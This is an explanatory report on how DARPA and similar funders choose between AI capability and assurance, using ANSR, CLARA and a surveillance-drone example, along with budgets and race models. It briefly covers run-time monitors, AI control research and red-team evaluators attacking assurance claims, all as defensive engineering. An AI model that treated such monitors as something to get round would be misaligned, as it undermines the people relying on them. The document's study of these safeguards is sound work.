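# How governments fund high-risk AI research and choose between assurance and capability

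## What is a high-risk AI research programme, and what do assurance and capability mean in one?

A high-risk AI research programme provides public funding, for a fixed term, for work that has a substantial chance of failing but would be very valuable if it succeeded. "High-risk" refers to the chance of technical failure, not to whether the AI is dangerous, though some of it is. The best-known American funder of such work is the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon agency that funded ARPANET, the precursor of the internet. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) funds similar research for the American intelligence agencies. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a civil body modelled on DARPA. Its Safeguarded AI programme aimed to obtain mathematical guarantees about AI systems.

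AI programmes at these agencies have two sorts of goal, capability and assurance. For a drone that an army sends over a city to map what is there, finding more of the vehicles in the streets is a capability. Avoiding buildings is also a capability, because a drone can do it well or badly. Assurance is the evidence a commander has, before take-off, that the drone will avoid buildings, including over streets where nobody has tested it. A clean record that nobody can explain provides rather little assurance.

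### How DARPA runs a programme

Each DARPA programme depends heavily on its programme manager, who designs it, picks the teams and recommends whether to keep funding them. Managers come from universities, companies or other parts of government and serve limited terms, usually three to five years. In theory, the limited term gives them little reason to prolong weak lines of work.

Before a programme starts, its manager has to answer eight questions that George Heilmeier, DARPA's director from 1975 to 1977, drew up. Paraphrased from DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism*, they are:

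1. What is the aim, in words free of jargon?
2. How do people do this today, and where does current practice stop?
3. What is new in the approach, and why should it work?
4. Who would care, and what would success change?
5. What are the risks?
6. What will it cost?
7. How long will it take?
8. Which "exams", midway and at the end, will show whether it has worked?

Practitioners differ on how strictly to take the list. Steven Buchsbaum, a former DARPA programme manager quoted by The Learning Agency, treats it as a "useful conversation starter". None of the eight questions is explicitly about evidence that the finished system will behave as intended. The question on risk could cover that, but it could also mean only the risk that the research fails. Assurance therefore becomes part of a programme when a manager writes it into the aim or the exams.

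DARPA then publishes a solicitation, which sets out the problem and invites bids. Universities, companies and laboratories compete, and the winners become "performers". Each office also keeps an open call for ideas that fit no existing programme. DARPA's *Information Processing Techniques Office Office-Wide* (2026), the open call of June 2026, requires bidders to send an abstract first, and only those DARPA invites may write a full proposal. DARPA advises bidders to sound out a programme manager before sending the abstract, and it excludes research that would mainly bring "evolutionary improvements".

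Most programmes are divided into technical areas with separate contracts. ANSR, a 2022 programme built around a surveillance drone much like the one above, had four areas, covering algorithms, assurance methods, the aircraft and its demonstrations, and evaluation. The work also runs in phases. CLARA, a 2026 programme that combines machine learning with logic, has a feasibility study as its base contract and a proof of concept as an option, with a combined ceiling of $2 million per team, according to DARPA's *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026). The option lets DARPA decide whether to buy the second phase, and the team has no claim to it.

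To judge progress, DARPA pays an independent evaluator to test the performers' systems and claims. In CLARA, the evaluator is called IV&V (independent verification and validation) and checks each system against tasks, data and baselines that the performers themselves proposed. In *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*, programme manager Grosof (2026) told bidders that the evaluator might start before them and develop a reasoning system for them to build on, in which case it would be testing systems based partly on its own work. ANSR's evaluator was to act as a red team, looking for conditions under which the assurance claims fail.

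DARPA has changed two names that appear in its documents on these programmes. ANSR came from the Information Innovation Office, which on 20 May 2026 went back to an older name, the Information Processing Techniques Office (DARPA, 2026). Under that name it had helped to start AI research and computer networking in the 1960s. DARPA presented the change as a return to first principles of computing, while DefenseScoop's *Why DARPA just renamed and reshaped 2 key technology offices* (2026) linked it to the agency's addition of faster AI deployment to its long-term research. After an executive order of 29 September 2026, DARPA also began to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "AI" on its current pages. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the new term covers the same technologies, and agencies need not revise older documents.

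### Basic research, applied research and advanced development

The Pentagon classifies its research funding by type of work. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Research, Development, Test, and Evaluation (RDT&E)* lists eight budget codes, and the three most relevant here are 6.1 for basic research, 6.2 for applied research and 6.3 for advanced technology development. Basic research seeks understanding "without specific applications towards processes or products in mind", according to the Pentagon definition reproduced in MITRE's *Budget Activity Codes*. Applied research works towards meeting a recognised military need. Advanced technology development builds components and combines them into prototypes to test in the field or in a realistic simulation.

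The code affects what counts as success. At 6.1, a good assurance result for the drone might be a theorem about a class of flight controllers. At 6.2 it might be a tool that finds faults in one simulated drone, and at 6.3 a series of live flights with a safety argument that the test range accepts. Grosof labelled CLARA 6.1, although Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program* described the solicitation as a call for basic and applied research. CLARA's teams work on unclassified problems of their own choosing and do not have to deliver a flying aircraft to DARPA. If CLARA meets every target, it will have shown that a method works on those problems, but not that a weapon is safe to field.

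Outsiders also tend to see less of the assurance evidence as it gets closer to a real system, which limits who can check the results. Government policy treats basic and applied research as "fundamental research", which teams can ordinarily publish. Teams whose work is closer to a weapon often can't publish as freely. For ANSR, DARPA expected some teams to need its permission before publishing.

### Three ways to get the evidence

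Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a model of a system satisfies a written specification. For the drone, the model might consist of equations for its motion and its controller, and the specification might be that it never comes within two metres of a building. A proof covers every situation the model can represent, including those no test flight has reached. It does not cover a gust of wind missing from the equations or a power line missing from the specification. DARPA's June 2026 open call named formal methods, the family of techniques that includes such proofs, as the agency's preferred route to resilient software, and claimed that, used judiciously, they can remove virtually all exploitable vulnerabilities. That claim is about ordinary software and does not carry over to a neural network trained on photographs, because nobody can write down exactly what "recognises a building"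 means for such a network.

An assurance case is a looser and broader approach, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, with evidence for each step. The main claim might be that the drone is safe enough to survey one district by day. Engineers then list the hazards, such as collision, loss of signal or a wrongly identified vehicle, and give whatever evidence they have about each, which may be a proof for the controller and simulated flights for the camera. The obvious weakness is that they may overlook a hazard.

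Run-time assurance leaves the learned component unproven and guards it during operation. A monitor watches the drone and, when it leaves safe bounds, hands control to a simple fallback that engineers trust, such as climbing and hovering. Engineers then need to prove only the monitor and the fallback, which are small. However, according to DARPA's *ANSR* page, a brittle learned component triggers the fallback often, and a drone that keeps stopping to hover stays safe but fails to map the area.

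### Two definitions from one agency

DARPA has no single meaning for assurance. In the ANSR solicitation, DARPA's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022), a system is trustworthy if it meets three conditions:

- It is robust to disturbances, both those that arise naturally in its setting and those that an adversary contrives.
- An assurance framework supports it, one that creates and analyses mixed evidence about safety and risk.
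- It is predictable with respect to a specification and to models of "fitness".

The CLARA solicitation, as quoted in the agency's published answers, defines assurance as "verifiability with strong explainability to humans, based on automated logical proofs". According to Grosof, verifiability means automatically checking that the system's outputs are correct, using a proof of each one, and explainability means that subject experts without expertise in logic or machine learning can follow the proof, find the wrong line and edit it.

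Suppose the drone concludes that a gap between two towers is clear, and flies through. Under the 2026 definition, it needs a proof of that conclusion, based on map data, sensor readings and rules, that an officer could read afterwards. A thousand uneventful flights would not substitute for the proof. Under the 2022 definition, the flights would count as evidence, especially if a red team chose the conditions, along with an honest estimate of the remaining risk and the proof itself.

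The 2026 definition is stricter about form, but it does not cover proofs that rest on false premises, a problem the older one was partly designed to address. If the camera's neural network misses a crane, the drone can validly infer that "the gap is clear" and still hit the crane. A prospective bidder raised a similar problem with DARPA, arguing that reasoning with probabilities guarantees nothing unless the learned components supply well-calibrated ones, meaning that things they rate at 90% turn out true about nine times in ten. DARPA replied that CLARA seeks inferences that carry probabilities together with information about those probabilities, such as upper and lower bounds. Such bounds are useful because they show how uncertain an inference is, but they can also be wrong if they come from a bad sensor model.

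Another bidder asked whether logical proofs were enough to establish explainability to humans, or whether teams should plan for ethics approval for studies with human subjects. DARPA did not expect any team except the evaluator to need approval. Most of the programme's developers therefore don't have to test the proofs on people before claiming that people will understand them.

The two texts come from different offices, ANSR from the information office and CLARA from the Defense Sciences Office, and each suits the research its office wanted to buy, so the difference between them should not be read as a change of mind between 2022 and 2026. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Researchers ask industry for enabling technologies in artificial intelligence* reported another wording from the information office, in which trustworthy systems work competently, deal appropriately with people and behave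 ethically. Under that wording, competence, which is a capability, is part of trustworthiness. A sensible working definition that covers all these uses is that assurance is evidence that a system will behave as specified, whether the evidence comes from proof, testing, monitoring or some mixture. Because this definition is so broad, two programmes can both report "high assurance" and have established quite different things.

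### Learning, rules and the hybrid

Both programmes bet on hybrid AI, which joins machine learning to symbolic reasoning. In machine learning, a program adjusts a large set of numbers until its outputs fit a set of examples. With enough labelled photographs, it can learn to pick out trucks in new pictures, a task for which nobody has managed to write adequate rules. But the numbers do not provide a reason that anyone can inspect, and performance may drop when the scene differs from the examples. The usual fix is more training, but DARPA noted in 2022 that this is not guaranteed to remove the fault. In the same document, DARPA called the trend towards ever larger models unsustainable, a judgement that now looks wrong. Its criticism about inspection and repair does not depend on that judgement, and Grosof made much the same criticism in 2026, though he was also arguing for his own programme.

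Symbolic reasoning, which CLARA calls automated reasoning, starts from explicit facts and rules, such as "this object is a tower" and "keep ten metres from towers". A program derives conclusions from them and shows the steps that led to each one. Grosof cites a 2015 pilot in which he and colleagues encoded a Federal Reserve banking regulation as rules. They reported answers about a thousand times faster than the largely manual practice at the time, with a false-alarm rate about a hundred times lower. These are the developers' own figures, and a regulation is close to an ideal case because somebody has already written the rules down.

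City streets are harder to describe in hand-written rules. Cyc, a decades-long attempt to write out common sense by hand, contains tens of millions of rules, and DARPA still judged it inadequate for many real tasks. Raw camera images suit rules even less. Computation is a further obstacle. In an example from Grosof's slides, a full account of how likely every combination of 600 true-or-false statements is needs 2<sup>600</sup> numbers, more than 10<sup>180</sup>. If the statements fall into 60 independent clusters of ten, it needs only 60 × 2<sup>10</sup>, or 61,440. Reasoning under uncertainty is therefore feasible when the problem has this kind of structure and a person or learning procedure can find it.

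So the drone needs learning to see the street, and rules would help it decide what to do there. The simplest way to combine the two is to have a learned model send questions to a reasoning tool. In *CLARA*, DARPA calls this the dominant approach in industry and considers its assurance weak. The tool's proof covers only the question it received, so whatever the model did before and after the call remains unchecked.

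Tighter combinations train the two parts together. DeepProbLog, a research system that Grosof uses as an illustration, can learn to add handwritten digits. A neural network assigns probabilities to the digits in two images, a logic program adds them, and the error in the total passes back through the addition rule to correct the network. The rule supplies the information the network needs to learn to recognise digits without anyone labelling them, so the combination improves capability as well as clarity. In another case, which DARPA cited in 2022, symbolic reasoning corrected a network's estimates of object positions in a scene and, in several tests, raised accuracy 30 to 40% above the baseline.

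In the digit example, though, a reader can check the addition but has no proof that the network recognised a 7 as a 7. CLARA aims to address this by putting logic inside the learning component, so that training and inference both use rules that a person can read. DARPA considers how to do this a research problem, and was asking for proposals at the start of 2026.

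## On what grounds do funders choose between assurance and capability?

American officials make this choice at several levels. The White House sets national research priorities, the Pentagon's leaders set military ones, a DARPA office picks its themes, and a programme manager turns a theme into goals and tests. Congress sets the budget. Most of these officials have asked for both assurance and capability without ranking them, which leaves the ranking to whoever writes the programme. The clearest exception is the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which puts speed first.

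### From the White House to the programme manager

The White House published America's AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. Part of the plan concerns research on interpretability (working out why a model produced a given output), control (keeping a system within set limits even when it misbehaves) and robustness (maintaining performance on unfamiliar or hostile inputs). The plan justifies this research on the grounds that unpredictability "can make it challenging to use advanced AI in defense, national security" and other work where lives are at stake (quoted in Breaking Defense). The White House therefore wanted assurance mainly so that the military could use the technology.

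Under the plan, DARPA is to lead new research on these subjects with the Commerce Department and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, according to *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan* by the advocacy group ARI. AI Forge, which DARPA presented in June 2026, has the same partners.

The White House promised both assurance and capability research a place in the next national strategy for AI research, without putting assurance first. The American Institute of Physics pointed out that the plan prioritises "theoretical, computational, and experimental research" to advance AI capabilities as well as "fundamental advancements" in interpretability, control and robustness. Georgetown University's CSET writes in *Trump's Plan for AI* that the capability research is meant to keep the United States ahead in discovering new AI paradigms. The plan does not divide money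 between the two, so an agency can cite it in support of either.

The political climate affects how a manager might argue for assurance. The law firm Steptoe observed in *National Security and the AI Action Plan* that the phrase "AI safety" appears nowhere in the plan and that the administration dislikes the concept, yet several sections address much the same problems and link them to national security. A proposal to make AI dependable enough for a commander to use probably has better prospects than the same research presented as AI safety.

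The Pentagon's leaders were much less even-handed. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads what the government now also calls the Department of War, issued an AI strategy to senior commanders and agency directors that adopted the principle that "speed wins" (Department of War, 2026). Hegseth added that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." He did not define alignment. AI researchers use the word for the match between a system's behaviour and its designers' intentions, while officials often use it for agreement between offices, but he put speed first under either meaning.

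The orders that follow are consistent with this. Hegseth wanted the military to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release, and made that a primary criterion for buying them. He listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the blockers to remove, along with slow contracting and hiring, and created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Seven lead projects must report how fast they deploy. Figures on usage and mission impact will mainly determine which efforts get more money and which the department drops. No equivalent figure measures how strong the evidence is that a system will behave as specified. The closest measure is a set of benchmarks for "model objectivity", meant to exclude models with ideological tuning.

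Usage is an awkward measure for assurance research. Evidence that persuades a commander to fly the survey drone raises usage and makes the team look successful. Evidence that the drone mistakes cranes for open sky may be worth more, but it lowers usage if the commander grounds the drone.

It is less clear how far this binds DARPA. The strategy is mostly about fielding models that already exist, and its public text sets no research aims for DARPA. But Hegseth told every defence agency, which includes DARPA, to name at least three projects that would follow the lead projects quickly. DARPA is also one of six organisations that answer to the Pentagon's chief technology officer, according to slides in the Department of War's *DoW Critical Technology Areas* (2026). That officer, Emil Michael, is also the under secretary for research and engineering and receives the monthly reports on deployment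 speed. In GAO's *Defense Research and Engineering* (2026), Congress's auditors called for better management and oversight of technology investments in this part of the Pentagon.

In its open call, DARPA's Information Processing Techniques Office presents assurance as a means to capability, saying it wants more energy-efficient and "assured" AI to advance military capabilities. The theme is broad enough to cover a theorem prover or a better drone, and the programme manager chooses between them, subject to the director's approval. ARIA's programme directors have similar freedom, and ARIA later moved money within Safeguarded AI from capability to assurance.

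### What public money adds

A common argument for assurance is that companies already pay for capability. Hegseth's strategy relies on "hundreds of billions" of dollars of private AI investment. A company can sell a better image recogniser, so it has reason to build one without a grant. If a government adds a little more money, it may get only what the market would have supplied a few months later. Evidence about how the recogniser behaves over a blacked-out city has far fewer buyers, so public money might pay for research that nobody else would do. Joe O'Brien of IAPS, a think tank on AI policy, made a version of this argument about the Action Plan. He welcomed the DARPA programme and wanted it to take on security and reliability problems that industry neglects, such as interactions among many AI agents.

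The argument is a sound reason to fund neglected work, but neglected work is not always assurance. Companies pay for some assurance because banks and hospitals do not want unreliable products, and they neglect some capabilities. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) argues that many important AI problems in national security remain underexplored because they lack immediate commercial uses. These could include identifying a vehicle under camouflage netting, which is a capability, and proving that a drone will not fly into a tower, which is assurance. The claim that military needs differ from commercial ones therefore supports public spending on both, but a manager still has to show that companies are neglecting the particular problem.

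This is harder to show when the measure of assurance rises with capability anyway. In the 2024 paper *Safetywashing*, Richard Ren and colleagues combined the results of a range of language models on standard capability tests into one general score per model, then checked how closely each of many safety benchmarks followed it. Many followed it closely, so a more capable model tended to get a better safety score on them whether or not anyone had worked on safety. Other benchmarks showed little relation to capability, and on some the more capable models did worse.

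The models in that comparison are now old, and the exact correlations may have changed, but the lesson is still useful to funders. Suppose a programme tests for assurance by measuring the share of factual questions that a model answers truthfully. If the next commercial model passes without the programme's help, the programme has paid for something that was coming anyway. That makes the benchmark a poor test of what the money achieved, although truthfulness still matters and the benchmark can still be useful for describing a model. A better test would compare systems of similar capability, or measure something that general improvement does not supply, such as a proof that a checker can verify. CLARA has an advantage here because it requires proofs, whatever its other limits.

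### Whether anyone will use the system

The Action Plan's own argument is about adoption. A commander who cannot predict what a system will do may not use it, and its capability is then worth nothing.

Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that the army will adopt the survey drone, which would be worth 100 units in use. Its expected value is 0.2 × 100 = 20. One team proposes to make it find more vehicles, which would raise its value in use to 130. Another proposes to gather evidence about its behaviour, which would raise the chance of adoption to 0.4. The last column of the table includes an expected harm of 120 units from crashes and wrongly identified vehicles whenever the army uses the drone.

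| Investment | Chance of adoption | Value in use | Expected value, ignoring harm | Expected value, after harm of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 100 | 20 | −4 |
| Capability | 0.2 | 130 | 26 | 2 |
| Assurance | 0.4 | 100 | 40 | −8 |
| Both | 0.4 | 130 | 52 | 4 |

If we ignore harm, assurance has the higher expected value, 40 compared with 26. Expected value is the chance of adoption multiplied by the value in use, so the better investment is the one that brings the larger proportional improvement. Assurance doubles the chance of adoption, while capability raises the value in use by 30%. Capability would be the better investment if it raised the value in use above 200, or if the evidence raised the chance of adoption to less than 0.26.

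The adoption argument is strong when people distrust a system, but it weakens as they become more likely to use it anyway. If the army already had a 0.8 chance of adopting the drone, perfect evidence could raise that only to 1, for an expected value of 100, while the better drone would give 0.8 × 130 = 104.

Each investment also raises the value of the other. Better vehicle detection adds 6 to the expected value of the distrusted drone, but 12 once the evidence has doubled its chance of adoption. This is a reasonable argument for programmes such as ANSR that pursue both aims, provided they have enough money to do both properly.

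The low starting figure is doubtful for at least some kinds of AI in the Pentagon of 2026. Hegseth's strategy gives three million civilian and military staff access to leading commercial models. When leaders order adoption, people may use a system even if little evidence supports it. This may also be happening with weapons. At a Senate hearing on 19 May 2026, Senator Joni Ernst said that the military was combining AI-driven targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace that Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, "was not designed to contemplate" (reported in The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*).

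If adoption is likely anyway, the case for assurance has to rest on preventing harm, which the simple sum leaves out. In the table's last column, the drone does more damage than good on average. Evidence that makes the army more willing to use it, without making it any safer, doubles the expected loss from 4 to 8, and capability now ranks above assurance. If the team gathering the evidence also finds and fixes the faults, reducing the expected harm from 120 to 20, the value of the assurance investment is 0.4 × (100 − 20) = 32, and assurance ranks first again. If the team instead convinces the army to abandon the drone, it avoids the expected loss of 4, though a funder who counts only adoption would record that as a failure.

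If funders support assurance because it increases adoption, they reward work that makes users more confident, even when that confidence is mistaken. Applicants should therefore state whether their assurance work will make the system safer, make its users more confident, or help users tell a good system from a bad one.

### When a rival is close

The main argument for prioritizing capability is that a rival may field useful AI first. The opening statement at the May hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) described China as "rapidly closing the gap" in AI, and Hegseth called military AI a race for the foreseeable future. If a rival fields useful AI a year earlier, a year spent on proofs could lead to deaths or a lost war. It might also be easier to add assurance later than to recover a lost lead.

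This argument depends on how much a small lead is worth. In formal models of such races, each state divides its resources between performance, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which reduces the chance of a disaster that harms everyone. The more a slight lead improves the odds of victory, the more dangerous the race usually is. States compete less when they discover that one is far ahead, but cut safety sharply when they discover that they are close. A state that overestimates its rival may also spend too much on capability. If these models are roughly right, the belief that China is closing the gap would lead a government to underinvest in assurance, and an exaggerated version of that belief would do so for no benefit.

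There is also a theoretical argument that more assurance can make things worse. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that must decide whether to deploy a technology before they have learned to minimise its risks. When the states are only moderately hostile, or the one behind is not very capable, the laggard holds off unless it catches up. Intense hostility can lead it to deploy while still behind. Safety knowledge makes each deployment less dangerous, which can make the rivals more willing to deploy.

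The second effect can outweigh the first, as a made-up example shows. Suppose early deployment carries a 10% chance of disaster and a rival has a 30% chance of deploying early, so the overall chance of disaster is 3%. New safety research then cuts the chance of disaster from early deployment to 6%, but it also reassures the rival, whose chance of deploying early rises to 60%. The overall chance of disaster is now 3.6%. The research would have lowered it if the rival's chance of deploying early had stayed below 50%.

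Some drivers similarly brake later when their cars have better brakes. But the effect has to be large to cancel the benefit, and a model cannot show that real governments respond so strongly. The model also concerns risks that states share, such as accidental escalation in a crisis or the uncontrolled spread of a technology. When a survey drone hits a building, the harm falls mostly on the drone's owner, so the argument is weak against ANSR. It is stronger against research that would make autonomous command systems look safe enough to deploy in a standoff. DARPA's basic research is normally public, so a rival could read those results and be reassured too.

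A narrower case for putting assurance first survives this objection. In the 2022 paper *Differential Technology Development*, Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues argued that governments and funders should influence the order in which technologies arrive, speeding up those that reduce risk and, where possible, delaying those that increase it. The reasoning is that a funder can rarely stop a technology that others want to build, but can often speed up the development of safeguards for it. For example, armies can build run-time monitors into drone swarms from the start if the monitors are developed first, but if the monitors arrive five years after the swarms, thousands of unmonitored drones may already be in service.

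Applied carefully, the principle takes account of boldness, because funders have to ask what others will do with a technology once it exists. A tool that detects dangerous behaviour and gives the user a reason to stop looks like a good candidate for funding, but a certificate that mainly encourages early use does not. The principle is harder to apply when the same work advances both assurance and capability. For example, an algorithm that lets a drone reason about obstacles makes it safer to fly and also makes it a better weapon. Funders who want to favour assurance therefore have to predict how people will use the results, and they may predict badly. Still, the risk that safety research will backfire seems a better reason for funders to choose it carefully than to leave it to others.

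### What the 2027 budget shows

DARPA's published budget figures are too coarse to show which arguments prevailed. The Department of War's summary of its research budget, *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), divides DARPA's request into lines that can each cover many programmes, and ANSR, CLARA and AI Forge do not have their own lines. The table gives the lines in millions of dollars for the 2026 and 2027 fiscal years, which begin in October of the previous calendar year.

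| DARPA budget line | Type of work | 2026 total | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging Opportunities | Basic research | 357.6 | 387.6 |
| Making, Maintaining, Supply Chain and Logistics | Applied research | 1,568.4 | 1,624.5 |
| Warfighting Performance | Applied research | 395.2 | 364.1 |
| Access and Awareness | Applied research | 105.3 | 110.1 |
| Effects | Applied research | 13.7 | none |
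| DARPA Advanced Technology Development | Advanced development | 1,618.1 | 1,568.1 |
| Advanced Complex Systems | Advanced development | 263.5 | 540.4 |
| Advanced Enabling Technologies | Advanced development | 337.5 | 331.0 |
| Management and support | Overheads | 129.3 | 113.5 |
| Total | | 4,788.5 | 5,039.4 |

The total rises by $251 million, or about 5%. Advanced Complex Systems alone rises by $277 million, so the other lines together shrink slightly. DARPA's basic research would grow by 8%, while basic research across the Pentagon would fall by 11% and applied research by 23%. DARPA is therefore becoming a more important source of early-stage military research, the category that includes most work on proofs about learning systems. These figures don't show whether the money will go to assurance.

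DARPA's largest applied research budget line, which holds nearly a third of the agency's 2027 request, shows the difficulty. In 2026 it combined AI with materials, electronics, quantum technology, cybersecurity and logistics, according to *Making, Maintaining, Supply Chain and Logistics*, a summary by HigherGov, a company that tracks government spending.

Descriptions of individual projects are more useful, though some projects are still hard to classify. HigherGov's *Information & Communications Technology* lists AI projects from DARPA's 2026 budget documents. Research on the robustness of battlefield AI is mainly assurance, and modelling how other agents think is mainly capability. Controlling a damaged vehicle with machine learning is a capability, but its purpose is to keep the vehicle behaving acceptably when something goes wrong. A tool that automatically finds and repairs software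 flaws is a capability that also provides assurance about the software it repairs. "Hybrid neuro-symbolic AI for trustworthy autonomy", which fairly describes ANSR, has both aims by design. CLARA also has both aims because it seeks better reasoning and proofs of the results. AI Forge is also hard to classify because NSF expects it to advance AI capabilities, while the Action Plan called for interpretability and control from the same partners.

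Counting AI spending by the titles of budget lines can also mislead. The Army had three lines for artificial intelligence and machine learning in 2026, worth $68 million together, and the 2027 request has no money under any of them. The Army may have stopped the work or moved it into lines with other names, and a count by title would show a fall to zero either way.

The 2027 budget includes much larger AI sums elsewhere, for computing infrastructure and drones. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* reported a new procurement request of $4.2 billion for computing infrastructure. At the May hearing, Ernst described a one-year rise in funding from $225 million to $55 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops and fields drones in large numbers. Buying data centres and drones costs far more than paying university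 teams to prove theorems, so the ratio between these sums and DARPA's is a poor measure of how highly officials value assurance. A fairer comparison would split spending on one type of work, such as applied research, between assurance and capability. Separately, the same budget would cut the operational testing account from $336 million to $112 million.

DARPA's 2027 request is entirely discretionary, so it depends on the annual appropriations bill, whereas the infrastructure request is entirely mandatory and depends on a separate reconciliation bill. The infrastructure request is part of the $350 billion in mandatory funding that the Department of War (2026) requested on top of $1.1 trillion in discretionary funding. All the 2027 figures are requests, and Congress had not passed that year's defence appropriations when the Congressional Research Service reviewed them.

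## How is one programme built to pursue both goals?

DARPA designed ANSR (Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning) to pursue capability and assurance with the same drone and schedule. In June 2022 it invited bids to build a drone that could survey a crowded city without a pilot, and to provide evidence that the drone would do so safely. It hoped that one technique, hybrid AI, could provide both the capability and the assurance.

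### The diagnosis and the bet

Soldiers who want to know what is happening in a district either go there or fly a drone by remote control and watch its video. They have to simultaneously tell fighters from bystanders, work out what people are doing, decide where to look next and keep the drone safe and hidden. In the ambitious mission described in the DARPA solicitation, the soldier only marks an area on a map. The drone explores it and builds a "common operating picture", a shared map of friendly, hostile and neutral parties with safe and dangerous routes. To shorten the time between spotting a target and acting on it, the drone also carries a payload for "effects", a military term that includes weapons. A human supervisor controls the payload's release. DARPA cited this payload as a reason to require strong guarantees about collisions and mission performance.

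In its launch statement, DARPA (2022) blamed the lack of such drones on weaknesses in both kinds of AI. It said that learned components are opaque and brittle, while symbolic ones can provide assurance but cope badly with real-world uncertainty. Engineers have long built autonomous aircraft out of explicit parts, such as if-then rules, equations of motion and lists of modes ("climb", "hover") with conditions for switching between them. They can analyse and reuse these parts, and formal verification has helped to harden some of them against cyberattack. But the rules don't cover situations that nobody anticipated.

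DARPA traced many of the faults of machine learning to two causes. Learned components cannot draw on background knowledge, and they treat each set of data as unrelated to the others. Suppose the drone films a truck going behind a warehouse and, eight seconds later, a truck coming out on the other side. A network that labels each image separately may count two trucks. If the system also has information about how fast trucks move and a rule that they don't vanish, it can infer that there is probably one. The added knowledge makes the count more accurate, which improves capability, and gives engineers an explicit rule to check, which helps with assurance.

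DARPA sketched how training might work. Ordinary training repeatedly adjusts a network's numbers to fit the data better. In the hybrid version, a second step searches for a combination of equations, rules or short programs that reproduces the same data. The measure of overall fit depends partly on that combination, which therefore influences the next adjustment to the network. The two steps alternate until the combination stops changing. When the drone is flying, the system similarly goes back and forth between the network and the combination until its answer is consistent with both. DARPA called this approach notional and left the actual architecture to bidders.

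DARPA had some early evidence for the bet. Besides the correction of object positions described earlier, it cited a 2020 paper by Anderson and colleagues on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. Their system learned policies written as a small program that people could read and verify. DARPA reported that the system performed well in a familiar environment and avoided crashes in an unfamiliar one. These results made the bet reasonable, but each came from a single application, and ANSR's drone would have to see, interpret and steer at the same time.

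Combining the two parts could also make assurance harder. DARPA listed the feedback between them as a challenge for proving properties of the whole system. The difficulty depends on whether the symbolic part controls what the drone does or only describes it. A proof about a rule constrains the drone's behaviour if the drone cannot move until the rule permits it. But if the rule is a summary that engineers extracted from the network, the network may depart from it in the situations that matter, and the proof won't show that.

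In *Intelligent Partnership in War* (Forecast International, 2025), Vincent Carchidi places ANSR in a longer history. In 2017 John Launchbury, a former director of the office that later launched ANSR, divided AI into a first wave of hand-written rules, a second of statistical learning and a third, still to come, of systems that can reason through unfamiliar problems. ANSR tries to reach the third by combining the first two. Carchidi infers from programmes like ANSR that DARPA considers confidence in purely neural systems unfounded. This is a fair account of DARPA's view in 2022, but an agency's decision to fund an approach is weak evidence that it will work. At least one ANSR performer also still uses large neural networks. SRI's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (DARPA)* describes TrinityNS, a framework that combines logic programming with foundation models, the large general-purpose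 networks whose growth DARPA had called unsustainable.

### Four technical areas

DARPA divided the work into four technical areas. The table gives the teams that it named in DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023).

| Technical area | Main job | What it hands to the others | Teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Algorithms and architectures | Combine learning and reasoning for perception, planning and control | Hybrid components in a form that assurance tools can analyse | UCLA, University of Central Florida, Monash, Carnegie Mellon, SRI, Vanderbilt, UC Berkeley, Collins Aerospace |
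| 2. Specification and assurance | Check components against the mission's requirements and estimate the remaining risk | Claims about when the drone will behave as specified, with evidence | SRI, Vanderbilt, UC Berkeley, Collins Aerospace |
| 3. Platform and demonstration | Provide the drone, a simulated copy of it and the missions | Practice problems, data and background knowledge, then a complete system to test | Systems & Technology Research (STR) |
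| 4. Assurance assays and evaluation | Attack the assurance claims and measure performance | Test results, baselines and better metrics | Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) |

Much of the work starts with the platform team, although it is numbered third. Suppose STR sets the problem of crossing a city block full of cranes, and supplies maps, sensor data and a drone that already has ordinary navigation software. An algorithm team builds a hybrid planner. An assurance team translates the planner into a form that formal tools can analyse, and works out under what conditions it will keep the drone away from obstacles. STR installs the planner on the drone, and APL looks for a street in which the assurance claim fails. To make these exchanges possible, DARPA put information-sharing agreements into every contract and required the teams to deliver their source code.

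DARPA planned a single award for evaluation. To avoid conflicts of interest and keep the tests objective, it barred any organisation that led the platform or evaluation work from winning any part of another area unless the teams involved were clearly separate. Developers who write their own tests tend to check for the failures they have already thought of. Similarly, a company that led the platform work would set the practice problems, and if it also built algorithms, it could choose problems that suited them.

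The assurance teams have no such separation from the developers. DARPA let bidders combine the first two areas in one proposal, and all four organisations it named for assurance are also building algorithms. This arrangement makes sense because people who have to prove something about a planner can ask for a design that makes the proof possible, and they are more likely to get it from a colleague. But they may also share the designer's blind spots, and they have an interest in their claims being confirmed. APL therefore does most of the independent checking.

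In 2023, DARPA described APL's job as testing the other teams' technologies and demonstrating their value to military missions. The second task gives APL some reason to choose easier tests, although there is no sign that it has done so. Under the solicitation, the evaluator also had to refine the metrics and identify the baselines. This was sensible because there was no settled way to measure trustworthiness, but it meant that APL would decide part of how the teams were judged after they had started work.

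### The assured region

DARPA did not ask the assurance teams for a single verdict of safe or unsafe. It asked them to work out where in the drone's range of possible behaviour a guarantee holds, using three terms:

- The **assured region** covers the situations in which analysis establishes that the drone meets its specification.
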